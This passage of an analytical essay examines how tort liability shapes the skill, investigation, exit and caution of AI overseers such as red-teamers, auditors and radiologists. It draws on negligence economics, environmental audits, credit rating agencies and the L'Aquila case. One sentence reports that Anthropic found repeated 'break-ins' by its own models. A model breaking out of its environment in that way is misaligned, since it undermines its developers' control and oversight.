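The parties now disagree about which court should hear the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The federal court in California does not appear to have ruled yet. According to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the province's premier, David Eby, blames the latest lawsuits on OpenAI's departure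 from mediation and says the province intends to join the litigation.

The choice of court could affect the families' compensation as much as any finding of fault. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, and judges now adjust that figure for inflation. California has no such cap for cases like these, but each negligent defendant there pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a California jury put most of the fault on the shooter, the families could therefore go uncompensated for much of that loss.

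## Whether heavier liability makes overseers more skilled and better informed

Liability can change what overseers do long before anyone is injured. The prospect of damages should encourage a radiologist to spend a month learning to read grainy scans, and a developer to pay for tests on an old scanner. But if courts expect more of people who have more skill or knowledge, people may also have a reason not to acquire that skill or knowledge.

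### Two ways skill can reduce harm

Economists usually assume that skill makes precautions less burdensome. In this model, a good driver can avoid an additional accident more easily than a bad driver can. Since people should take a precaution whenever its burden is smaller than the harm it prevents, the good driver has to take more precautions, and the efficient standard of care is higher for experts.

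Korsmo (2012), in *Tailoring the Negligence Standard and a New Model of Injurer Skill*, calls that assumption misleading for many common accidents. In his alternative model, a good driver causes fewer accidents than a bad one who takes the same care. Further precautions would therefore prevent less harm, so the efficient standard of care is lower for experts. Korsmo (2013) writes in *Lost in Translation* that legal economists had focused almost entirely on the first model, although the two lead to sharply different prescriptions.

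Write *x* for the amount of care, *C*(*x*) for what it costs an unskilled person and *H*(*x*) for the accident losses she should expect. If skill makes someone *s* times better, the first model looks for the level of care that minimises

*C*(*x*) ÷ *s* + *H*(*x*),

and the second for the level that minimises

*C*(*x*) + *H*(*x*) ÷ *s*.

Raising *s* lowers the total in both, but it increases the best level of care in the first and reduces it in the second.

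Whether the two kinds of skill differ depends on how the law measures care. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, note that they are the same if care means reducing risk by a given amount. For example, a rule that no reviewer may miss more than 5% of tumours would be easier for a skilled reviewer to meet. But courts usually consider what someone did, such as how many times she looked, and then the choice of model matters.

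### Reviewing, red-teaming and auditing

Both models can apply to a person who reviews AI outputs. Suppose one output in 100 contains an error that would cost $10,000, so the expected harm is $100 per output. On each check, an expert misses 10% of errors and a generalist misses 50%, and the checks are independent.

| | Harm prevented by the expert | Harm prevented by the generalist |
|---|---|---|
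| First look | $90 | $50 |
| Second look | $9 | $25 |

If a look costs $60, only the expert has to look, as the first model predicts. If it costs $20, she has to look once and the generalist twice, as the second model predicts.

Repeated looks are rarely independent, though. A generalist who missed an error because her attention slipped may well catch it the second time, but one who doesn't know what a faint tumour looks like could still miss it after hours of studying the scan. The second model therefore fits lapses of attention, and the first fits errors that only an expert can recognise. The case for asking more of the expert is stronger when the error is harder to recognise.

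Red-teaming mostly resembles the first model. A novice working through a list of known attacks will soon stop finding anything new. An expert can invent attacks, so a tenth day of her testing may be worth paying for even when a third day of the novice's is not.

Auditors use both kinds of skill. A good auditor knows which records to sample, so she can safely read fewer of them, as in the second model. When something looks wrong, she can also investigate it with less effort than a poor auditor, as in the first. The European court's ruling on the breast implant certifier fits this pattern, since it gave notified bodies discretion over routine inspections but required them to act on warning signs.

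### The case for tailoring the standard to the person

Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to replace the reasonable person with the "reasonable you". A court would base the standard on what it could learn about the defendant's abilities and record, much as insurers already do when they price a policy. In their main example, an accident costs $100 and people can take low, medium or high care.

| Care | Chance of an accident | Skilled person's spending on care | Total cost, skilled | Unskilled person's spending on care | Total cost, unskilled |
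|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | $3 | $25 | $9 | $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $8 | $18 | $24 | $34 |
| High | 2% | $13 | $15 | $39 | $41 |

If everyone must meet the same standard, medium care is best, and the total averages $26 when the two groups are equally large. Requiring high care from skilled people and low care from unskilled people reduces the average to $23 and spreads the burden more evenly. Under the single standard, an unskilled person spends three times as much on care as a skilled one, while under the tailored standards they spend $9 and $13.

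The gain from tailoring the standard of care to skill may come entirely from the skilled group. Suppose courts charge a careless person only for the extra harm that her carelessness causes. An unskilled person who takes low care instead of medium then spends $9 on care and expects to pay $12 in damages. Her total of $21 is less than the $24 that complying with a medium standard costs, so she already takes the low level of care that is efficient for her. A skilled person has no such reason to exceed a medium standard. The economic case for tailoring therefore rests largely on demanding more from experts.

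### The effect on training

Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that demanding more from skilled people can discourage them from becoming skilled. In the example above, training would save society $16 by reducing the lowest total cost from $31 to $15. But under tailored standards, the person who trains has to spend $13 on care instead of $9, so she would refuse the training even if it were free.

They also work through the second model, in which care costs everybody the same but a safe person causes a third as many accidents as a risky one. The table below compares society's gain from training with the trained person's gain, before subtracting the cost of the training.

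| | Society's gain | Trained person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Skill makes care cheaper, one standard | $16 | $16 |
| Skill makes care cheaper, tailored standards | $16 | −$4 |
| Skill reduces harm, one standard | $10 | $0 |
| Skill reduces harm, tailored standards | $12 | $20 |

In the first row, a single standard gives the person exactly the right incentive to train because she keeps everything she saves. In the third row, it gives her no incentive, because she must take the same care as before and her victims get the benefit of her training. Tailoring the standard in that row gives her too much incentive, although with other figures it could give her too little.

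One answer is to judge people by the skill they should have acquired. Ben-Shahar and Porat say that tailoring the standard to each person would clearly be better than a single standard if a doctor could not use her own lack of skill as a defence. They admit that a court would need a lot of information, because the right amount of training differs from person to person. The profession or trade principle, a rough substitute, holds every radiologist to a radiologist's ordinary skill, so she gains nothing by skipping basic training. She still has a reason not to acquire skill beyond that level, because American courts can count it against her.

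Employers may also have a reason to avoid skilled overseers, since a hospital usually pays the damages when its staff are negligent. Ben-Shahar and Porat warn that firms might prefer less skilled employees if skill raises the standard they are held to. In AI oversight, this preference would often cost a hospital more than it saved, because less skilled reviewers miss more failures and so give patients more reasons to sue.

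### When leniency would encourage training

Korsmo (2016) gives an example in which the second model produces too little training. A level of care *x* costs e^(0.1*x*) − 1 dollars, and an untrained person causes expected losses of 100e^(−0.1*x*) dollars. Training costs $7 and cuts those losses by 80% at every level of care.

The best level of care is about 23 for an untrained person and about 15 for a trained one. Anyone who meets the standard owes no damages, so victims bear the remaining losses.

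| | Care and training | Losses left to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, best standard | $9.00 | $10.00 | $19.00 |
| Trained, best standard | $10.47 | $4.47 | $14.94 |
| Trained, more lenient standard | $9.00 | $6.67 | $15.67 |

Training would save society about $4, but it would raise a person's own costs from $9.00 to $10.47, so they stay untrained. Korsmo proposes demanding less care from trained people than would be ideal if they had already trained. With a standard just below 11, training costs them slightly less than staying untrained, so they train, and society's total cost falls from $19 to about $15.70. That is about 70 cents more than the ideal, which is worth accepting if the ideal is unattainable.

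Several assumptions drive this result, and they fit some overseers badly.

In this example, the threat of liability is the only reason to train. A pay rise worth $1.50 would have the same effect as the lenient standard, without leaving victims worse off. In practice, hospitals pay specialists more, and most radiologists probably trained for reasons that had little to do with negligence law.

The $7 also has to be large compared with the cost of care. A trained person saves about $5.53 on care under the best standards, so she would train without any leniency if training cost less than that. Training would easily cost less for a radiologist who spreads the cost of a course over 50,000 scans, but it might not for a red-teamer who has to learn the weaknesses of each new model before testing it.

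The example also assumes that a court can tell who has trained but cannot hold people responsible for working untrained. If the court made untrained people pay for every loss they caused, staying untrained would cost them at least $19, so they would train for $10.47 and take the best level of care. Licensing has much the same effect for radiologists, but red-teamers have no equivalent.

The argument for leniency assumes that skill reduces harm directly. If training instead reduced the cost of care to a fifth, a single standard would be enough to encourage it. Care that costs an untrained person $9.00 would cost a trained person $1.80, a saving of $7.20 for $7 spent on training. In red-teaming, skill mostly reduces harm directly, so courts could encourage training by holding all red-teamers to the same ordinary standard, without raising it for the most skilled.

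### When finding a risk creates liability

An overseer can be highly skilled and still avoid learning about a particular danger. The economic analysis of that choice goes back to Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his findings. Strict liability gives people the right incentive to investigate, because they pay for all the harm they cause and so benefit from any investigation worth its cost. Negligence may or may not do so, depending on details such as whether a court considers the decision to investigate or only the care taken afterwards.

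This reassuring result depends on Shavell's assumption that investigating a problem does not make others more likely to detect it, as Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. In practice, an investigation produces emails, test results and employees who can testify.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's program thinks there is a 20% chance that a flaw has already caused $1 million of harm. If it has, it will cause another $1 million unless the developer spends $100,000 to fix it. Testing for the flaw costs $10,000. Without a test, injured patients would trace the harm to the flaw only a quarter of the time.

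| Developer's choice | Expected bill |
|---|---|
| No test | $100,000 |
| Test that leaves patients' chance of tracing past harm unchanged | $80,000 |
| Test that certainly reveals the past harm | $230,000 |

The test would prevent an expected $200,000 of future harm at an expected cost of $30,000, including the possible repair. The developer runs it under Shavell's assumption, but not if the results will reach the patients' lawyers, who could use them to seek damages for harm that has already happened. The developer therefore has a better reason to test before launch than a year afterwards, unless it expects to find something it can't fix.

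Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, propose setting fines according to how hard a company investigated. In one version, the more the regulator relied on the company's own audit to find the violation, the more it reduces the fine. If the liabilities in the table were fines, charging a quarter of the usual amount for the past harm would bring the developer's bill back to $80,000. The idea is harder to apply to damages because reducing them would leave the patients with less compensation.

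A radiologist who learns that the program misses tumours on grainy images can usually meet her duty by warning her manager and reading those scans more carefully. Unlike the developer, she does not have to pay for the repair, and reporting a flaw rarely exposes her to claims over scans she read competently. The overseer's client is therefore more tempted than the overseer to avoid learning about flaws. But the client often decides what the overseer can examine, and a developer that doesn't want to know how the program performs on images from old scanners can leave them out of the red-teamer's contract.

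Insurance gives overseers another reason to avoid learning how risky their work is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that people with access to insurance may turn down information about their own risks even when it is free. For example, a certifier might face a premium of $10,000 if its work were known to be safe and $90,000 if it were known to be dangerous. If both are equally likely and nobody knows which is true, an insurer could charge it $50,000. Finding out would put that middle premium at risk, so a cautious certifier will do it only if the knowledge would save enough by improving its work. Insurers can weaken this effect by raising premiums after claims.

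### Developers of frontier models

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the incentive to avoid evidence is especially troubling for frontier AI. A company can use tests of its model to show that it took care, but the same records may help claimants prove that the model caused their injuries. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars face similar pressures, but regulators also require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan considers regulation of frontier AI too weak to do the same, even though society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

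Strict liability would not solve this problem. Claimants would no longer have to prove that the company was careless, but they would still have to prove that its model caused the harm, so evidence of causation would become even more damaging to the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model that could help with cyberattacks. If customers use the model through the company's servers, logs may link it to an attack. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the model is riskier but may therefore be cheaper for the company under strict liability, whereas under negligence the company would also have to consider that a court might find the release itself careless.

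Outside evaluators face some of these pressures too. Many come from the leading AI companies, and Ramakrishnan notes that they depend on those companies' voluntary cooperation for access. An evaluator that uncovers expensive problems may worry that its client won't invite it back.

The theory doesn't predict everything developers do. After finding a fourth break-in by its models, Anthropic searched far more transcripts for other break-ins, even though finding one would not have served its legal interests. Reputation, staff pressure and sincere concern for safety can all outweigh the fear of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan accepts that narrow self-interest doesn't explain everything but thinks it unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

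### What happened with environmental audits

American manufacturers faced this choice in the 1990s, when some checked their own pollution, reported the violations they found to regulators and received large fines. Industry groups argued that such cases would discourage companies from checking. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy of reducing fines for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Many states went further and passed laws that kept audit findings out of court or protected companies from penalties.

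The state laws seem to have made little difference to how many factories did audits. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report a survey of 988 manufacturing sites.

| State had | Sites that audited | Auditing sites that had disclosed a violation |
|---|---|---|
| An audit protection law | 78% | 28% |
| A more limited audit policy | 82% | 29% |
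| Neither | 80% | 29% |

The differences in audit rates were not statistically significant. Still, among sites that did not audit, 57% of those in states with neither a protection law nor a policy said a very important reason was that regulators might use the results against them, as did 47% even in states with a protection law. Among sites that did audit, 90% said a very important reason was to measure compliance and correct violations before inspectors found them.

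Stoner and Miller conclude that the threat of inspection does more to encourage audits than legal protection does. They worked for the EPA, which opposed the state laws and funded the survey but did not design or conduct it. Only 41% of the sites approached took part. More importantly, the survey counted audits without measuring how thorough they were. A factory afraid of what it might find could audit every year and check only its paperwork.

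The disclosures that companies made under the EPA's policy fit that suspicion. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 self-disclosed violations from 1994 to 1999 with violations the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. The average proposed fine was $5,674 for self-disclosed violations, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. The telephone company GTE reported 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

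This doesn't prove that companies avoided looking for serious pollution, because they may have found it, fixed it and said nothing. Paperwork violations may also be easier to find, and the policy rewarded companies for reporting them. It waived the part of the fine meant as punishment but not the part that recovered what the company had saved by breaking the rules. GTE had saved only about $52,000, and the policy waived a further $2.38 million. A factory that had saved millions by not treating its waste would still have had to pay those millions back, so it would have gained much less from reporting itself.

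The number of audits or disclosed incidents would likewise be a poor measure of whether an AI developer wants to know about its risks. A company could report hundreds of incomplete logs without ever checking whether its program misses tumours in a particular group of patients. A regulator would learn more by examining what the company's tests covered and running some of its own.

### Making ignorance expensive

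The law can also penalise people for not finding out, because negligence depends on what they should have known as well as what they knew. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost even though their captains did not know a gale was coming. In *Stokes*, the judge said that employers must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge about risks. A radiologist who never opens safety bulletins therefore gains little legal protection from her ignorance if competent colleagues read them.

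Deliberate ignorance can even count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check whether selling it would infringe any American patent. It didn't tell him about the copying, and he missed the rival's patent. The US Supreme Court treated the company as knowing about the patent because it had believed one was highly likely to exist and had deliberately avoided finding out. Patent law required knowledge in that case, but a negligence claimant needs to show only that a reasonable company would have asked. A developer that hides a known weak spot from its auditor would probably do badly under either test.

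Claimants already argue that AI developers tested too little. According to Ramakrishnan, the Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Both sides treat a lack of testing as something that would count against the company. This gives developers a reason to test, which partly offsets their fear of creating evidence that could be used against them.

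It is hard to prove what a missing test would have shown, and the less the developer investigated, the less evidence there is. Courts sometimes infer causation when a careless act increased the risk of the kind of harm that followed. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The appeals court allowed the inference that the overdose caused the disease, although no one could rule out that a normal dose would have had the same effect.

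Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add penalties when a developer has wrongfully injured someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not employ competent, independent auditors. In the developer example above, if testing would reveal all the past harm, the extra penalty for not testing would have to exceed $2.6 million to make testing cheaper. That is more than the $2 million of harm because injured patients would discover the flaw only a quarter of the time.

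Such penalties still depend on someone discovering the harm, and they do little to deter a company that the damages would already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate their models in advance, and that independent experts or officials should have the power to check that they have. For the hospital's program, the duty could require tests on every common make of scanner before launch. The developer could then no longer save money by not investigating, and the red-teamer would not have to persuade her client to let her run the tests.

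## How liability affects who takes on oversight work and how cautiously they do it

Experts can avoid liability for missed failures by refusing oversight work instead of becoming more skilled or careful. Those who accept the work can protect themselves by raising the alarm over anything that looks slightly odd. Either response can leave the public with worse oversight, even if the experts who stay miss fewer failures than before.

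### The decision to take the work

An expert who weighs only costs and benefits will take an oversight job if

*w* + *v* > *a* + *q*(*d* + *k* + *r*).

Here *w* is the pay, *v* is the value she puts on other rewards, such as interest or standing among colleagues, and *a* is what she could earn elsewhere in the same time. The chance that someone sues her is *q*. If sued, she expects to pay *d* in damages and *k* in defence costs, and to lose *r* from harm to her reputation.

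Suppose a developer offers a red-teamer $15,000 for three weeks' work. She values the experience at $1,000 and could earn $12,000 elsewhere, so the job leaves her $4,000 better off before legal risk. She thinks there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $150,000 in damages, $100,000 in defence costs and $50,000 in lost work. The expected cost is $3,000, so she accepts. If courts double the damages, the expected cost rises to $4,500, and she refuses unless the developer pays at least $500 more.

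Most developers would pay the extra $500, but a volunteer has no fee to raise. Someone who tests a charity's chatbot in the evenings, and values the work $4,000 more than the free time it takes, would stop if she faced the same $4,500 risk. The charity may not have the money to pay her to continue.

Insurance can cover most of the damages and defence costs of a lawsuit, but not the lost time or reputation. Jena and colleagues (2011) found that 7.4% of American doctors faced a malpractice claim in a given year, while only 1.6% had a claim that led to a payment. Seabury and colleagues (2013) estimated that the average doctor spends almost 11% of a 40-year career with a claim unresolved. More frequent lawsuits may therefore deter insured experts more than larger damages would. Expecting more of experts makes lawsuits more common, because it gives injured people grounds to sue over misses that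 would not otherwise have been negligent.

It also matters which experts leave. The most skilled usually have the best alternatives (high *a*), but they also miss fewer failures (low *q*). A court that judges an exceptional expert against her own record takes away part of the advantage she gets from missing fewer failures, which gives her more reason to take other work.

### How many experts a stricter rule can afford to lose

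In the earlier example about inferring carelessness, experts missed 16% of failures on average and generalists 43%. If experts fill 80% of oversight posts and generalists fill the rest, the failures that get through are

0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 43% = 21.4%.

Now suppose that heavier liability makes every expert careful, which reduces their misses to 10%. Some experts leave, and generalists take over their posts.

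| Posts that experts still fill | Failures missed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.6% |
| 70% | 19.9% |
| 65.5% | 21.4% |
| 60% | 23.2% |
| 50% | 26.5% |

Heavier liability helps only while experts fill more than about 65% of the posts. Write *m* for the experts' original miss rate, *n* for their new one and *g* for the generalists'. The largest fraction of experts who can leave before the public is worse off is

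(*m* − *n*) ÷ (*g* − *n*),

which here is 6 ÷ 33, or about 18%. The experts' original share of posts does not appear in the formula, so the limit would be the same if they had filled only 20% of posts to begin with.

The share of experts who can leave before the public is worse off depends heavily on how much liability improves those who stay. If their miss rate falls only from 16% to 15%, the limit is 3.6%. The limit also depends on who replaces the experts who leave. If nobody does, every failure in their share of the work gets through, and the limit is under 7%. If an AI monitor that misses 20% of failures takes over, the limit is 60%. Better monitors would make losing experts less harmful, provided they catch the kinds of failure the experts used to catch and someone competent still responds to their alerts.

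### When careful clients leave first

Liability can also change which developers an auditor works for. Hamdani (2003) observes in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers who face more liability will charge more. A gatekeeper who can't tell wrongdoers from honest clients has to charge both the same fee, so the increase may drive only the honest ones out of the market.

In a hypothetical market of 80 careful AI developers and 20 careless ones, each audit costs the auditor $30,000. The auditor also expects to pay $400,000 in damages for each careless developer it certifies and nothing for a careful one. Spread across all 100 developers, the damages add $80,000 to each fee, so the auditor charges $110,000. If a certificate is worth only $100,000 to a careful developer, all 80 careful developers leave.

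The auditor then has only careless clients and must charge them $430,000. They will pay if a certificate is worth $500,000 to them, perhaps because it lets them sell a program that buyers would refuse if they knew how little it had been tested. If a certificate is worth only $300,000 to them, they leave too, and nobody buys certificates. Langenbucher notes that Hamdani also considers it possible that liability changes nothing, which would happen in this market if careful developers valued a certificate at $150,000.

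Hamdani accepts that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients and prevent misconduct. If a $15,000 test reliably exposed careless developers, the auditor could turn them away and charge careful ones $45,000. Experts are more likely to know of such a test, so heavier liability should do the least damage to a market where auditors are skilled. But skill only helps if auditors have enough access to use it. When a developer decides what its auditor sees, as frontier model developers largely do, even an excellent auditor may have to charge every developer for the average risk.

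### Rating agencies refuse to be called experts

The clearest case of experts refusing liability is that of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. American companies that offer securities to the public must register a document describing the securities, and accountants whose work appears in it must consent to being named as experts. Investors can then sue the accountants if their part is materially false, but accountants who can show that they investigated it reasonably are not liable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, exempted the leading rating agencies from this liability. Congress abolished the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law signed on 21 July 2010.

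Fitch, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and DBRS all refused to consent. Another SEC rule required offering documents for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so the refusals stopped new public offerings. According to Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010), the first deal to stall was a $1.082 billion offering by Ford's finance company, backed by car loans. Ford wrote to the SEC on 22 July, and the same day the SEC's staff said that for six months they would not recommend action against issuers who left the ratings out.

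The agencies did not change their minds. In November, SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" because, according to their letter *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), registered offerings could not otherwise continue. Eleven years later, ten organisations and individuals were still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

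The agencies kept rating bonds but refused to let their ratings appear where the new liability would apply. Fitch argued that ratings are predictions, which nobody can verify as facts the way an accountant verifies a bank balance. An evaluator who estimates the risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe could make the same argument. But accountants have accepted liability as experts for decades and still audit companies.

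The agencies' bargaining position probably mattered as much as the liability. The law required their ratings, and the SEC could not quickly replace the few agencies that existed. According to Hamilton (2011), however, the Massachusetts attorney general pointed out that the SEC could recognise new agencies willing to accept the liability. The immediate damage was also smaller than the phrase "frozen market" suggests. In *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010), the head of the responsible SEC division said that few issuers were using that market at the time, and that the law should not meaningfully affect ordinary corporate debt.

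### The L'Aquila convictions and resignations

An earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian town of L'Aquila in April 2009. Six days earlier, after weeks of small tremors, members of the national Major Risks Commission had met there to assess the danger. On 22 October 2012 a court convicted seven participants of manslaughter, six of them scientists or engineers, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors argued that they had not properly informed residents of the risk, but many scientists abroad thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake.

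The commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned the next day with two other members, and a senior official responsible for earthquake and volcano risk also left his post, according to the Associated Press' *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012). RNZ's *Italy disaster body head quits over ruling* quotes Maiani's prediction: "This is the end of scientists giving consultations to the state."

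Blitz Quotidiano reported that the Italian cabinet asked the commission's members to withdraw their resignations, and within days the members suspended them. According to the same outlet, Maiani explained that a letter from the prime minister's office had cautiously raised the possibility of new rules to protect the commission when it advises on very controversial questions. Like the rating agencies, the members had used the threat of leaving to seek better terms.

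An appeal court overturned the six experts' convictions in November 2014, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed their acquittal on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the seventh defendant, Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the civil protection service. He had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. The appeal judges had acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not over 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014).

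Anyone deciding in 2012 whether to join the commission could not have known how the appeals would end. Even an expert who was sure of acquittal would have had to consider three years of uncertainty and the cost of a defence. In the formula above, *k* and *r* can be large even when *d* turns out to be zero.

### Security officers and trial safety boards

Two American cases, one criminal and one civil, alarmed corporate security chiefs. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a government investigation and concealing a crime after he hid a 2016 data breach from regulators. He received three years' probation. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security before Russian hackers compromised its software. A judge dismissed most of the claims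 in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

The security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 chief information security officers in 2024. Two thirds were worried about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join a company that didn't insure them against it. Another security company, BlackFog, surveyed 400 British and American respondents, and 70% said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. But 41% thought the trend had made boards take security more seriously.

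Neither survey counted how many officers resigned or turned down a job, and the companies that ran them sell products to the people they questioned. The fear also goes beyond what the defendants were accused of. Prosecutors accused Sullivan of a cover-up, and the SEC accused Brown of taking part in misleading statements. Neither faced legal action merely for failing to detect an intruder, but an AI auditor who reads about such a case may remember only that someone in a similar job ended up in court.

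The independent experts on clinical trials' data monitoring committees are a closer equivalent to volunteer red-teamers. They review results during a trial, recommend stopping it if a treatment is harming people, and earn modest fees or nothing. *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members* (DeMets et al., 2004) warned that members could be sued and that their contracts sometimes protected only the trial's sponsor. DeMets and his colleagues had long experience of these committees, so their worry deserves some weight. But nobody seems to have counted the experts who declined to serve because of this risk, and sponsors have continued to find members for large trials.

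### What malpractice law does to the supply of doctors

Researchers have measured exit much better in medicine, and have found less of it than doctors' statements suggest. The best comparison comes from Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance premiums rose sharply from 1999. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 of the state's doctors in high-risk specialties, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures that often go wrong.

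Mello and colleagues (2007) checked the state's insurance records for 1993 to 2002. The share of high-risk specialists who restricted their practice did not appear to grow after premiums rose, although the number of obstetrician-gynaecologists fell by 8% in three years. The records suggest that many of the changes doctors blamed on liability would have happened anyway, but they don't prove that doctors exaggerated, because they end just before the survey.

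Studies of reductions in liability also find small effects or none. Kessler, Sage and Becker (2005) compared American states and found that laws directly limiting malpractice awards increased the supply of doctors by about 3.3% after three years. Hyman, Silver, Black and Paik (2015) found no evidence that Texas's 2003 cap on damages for pain and suffering increased the state's number of doctors per resident, although politicians had credited the cap with attracting thousands of doctors.

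An 8% loss is well below the 18% limit calculated earlier. But that limit is based on liability cutting experts' misses from 16% to 10%, and evidence from medicine gives little reason to expect so large a drop. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care, most of which found no association between the two. If liability reduced misses only to 15% and 8% of the experts left, it would do more harm than good. The lack of improvement among experts who stay may therefore weaken the case for heavier liability more than departures do.

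Doctors are also less likely than most workers to leave their field. They have trained for a decade or more to enter a licensed profession, and few other jobs would use that training or pay as well. A red-teamer can usually move to building AI models or to ordinary security work, where she may well earn more and nobody will sue her over a patient's missed tumour. The medical figures therefore probably understate how many red-teamers would leave if they faced the same liability.

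### Raising more alarms

Experts who stay in oversight work may respond to heavier liability by reporting more possible failures. Some of this is what the law intends, since overseers who used to ignore faint warning signs perhaps should have been investigating them. But overseers may also report too much, because they are more likely to be sued for missing a failure than for raising a false alarm.

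Suppose an expert checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a failure. At first she misses 16 failures and wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs (198 false alarms). Afraid of being sued, she starts to flag anything doubtful. She now misses only 10 failures but wrongly flags 8% of the sound outputs (792 false alarms). If each failure would cause $10,000 of harm, catching six more prevents $60,000 of harm. But she also raises 594 more false alarms, so her caution is worthwhile only if each one costs less than about $100 to resolve. Asking a colleague to glance at a scan might cost less than that, but a biopsy costs far more, and the patient bears part of the cost.

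Rating agencies face the same asymmetry. Investors may sue over a high rating for a company that collapses, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for one that survives. The Dodd-Frank Act increased this asymmetry by making it easier for investors to sue over a rating and for the SEC to impose penalties. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, compares corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012, before and after the Act passed in July 2010. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times greater after the Act. Investors also seemed to take warnings less seriously. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

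The false-warning figure is an imperfect measure of rating errors. Dimitrov and colleagues count a warning as false if an agency rates a bond as speculative (below investment grade) and the bond doesn't default within a year. Most speculative bonds survive any given year even when the rating is right, so the figure rises almost automatically when agencies give more low ratings, whether or not those ratings are deserved.

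The price evidence is stronger, but other researchers have read it differently. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014, treating the financial crisis as a separate period. Downgrades of simple companies, such as those with few lines of business, moved prices more after the Act than before the crisis. The effect of downgrades on prices did not change significantly for complex companies, including banks.

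The choice of baseline could explain part of the disagreement. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades moved prices most during the crisis, which Dimitrov and colleagues included in their earlier period. Prices might therefore have reacted less after July 2010 even without the Act. However, Dimitrov and colleagues did adjust for economic conditions. They also found larger changes in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition from Fitch and so had more reputation to protect, a pattern that a general recovery would not obviously produce.

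Both results are discouraging for frontier AI. Jankowitsch and colleagues attribute their result to the cost of information. The threat of liability can persuade an agency to investigate a simple company, but a complex one may still be too expensive to understand properly. An AI model is much harder to understand than most companies, so liability might lead its evaluators to issue more warnings without learning more about the model. Developers and governments would then learn to discount those warnings.

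Excessive caution can also hurt the companies overseers assess. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings, for which another downgrade would be costly, borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies with no rating. A small AI developer might similarly abandon a useful medical program because it expects an overly cautious auditor to fail the program.

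### Italian warnings after the prosecutions

On 31 January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, a mayor in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany responded to a week of tremors by evacuating a town centre. Neighbouring councils followed, emptying hospitals and care homes and advising thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters. No large earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day.

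The head of Italy's civil protection service called the evacuation "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence", according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*. His spokeswoman said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero. The president of the national geophysics institute agreed that the convictions had affected scientists, but he also blamed poor communication between officials that night. The alarm had spread from a single tweet, in which a council advised residents to sleep away from home. We can't tell from one evacuation how much each cause contributed.

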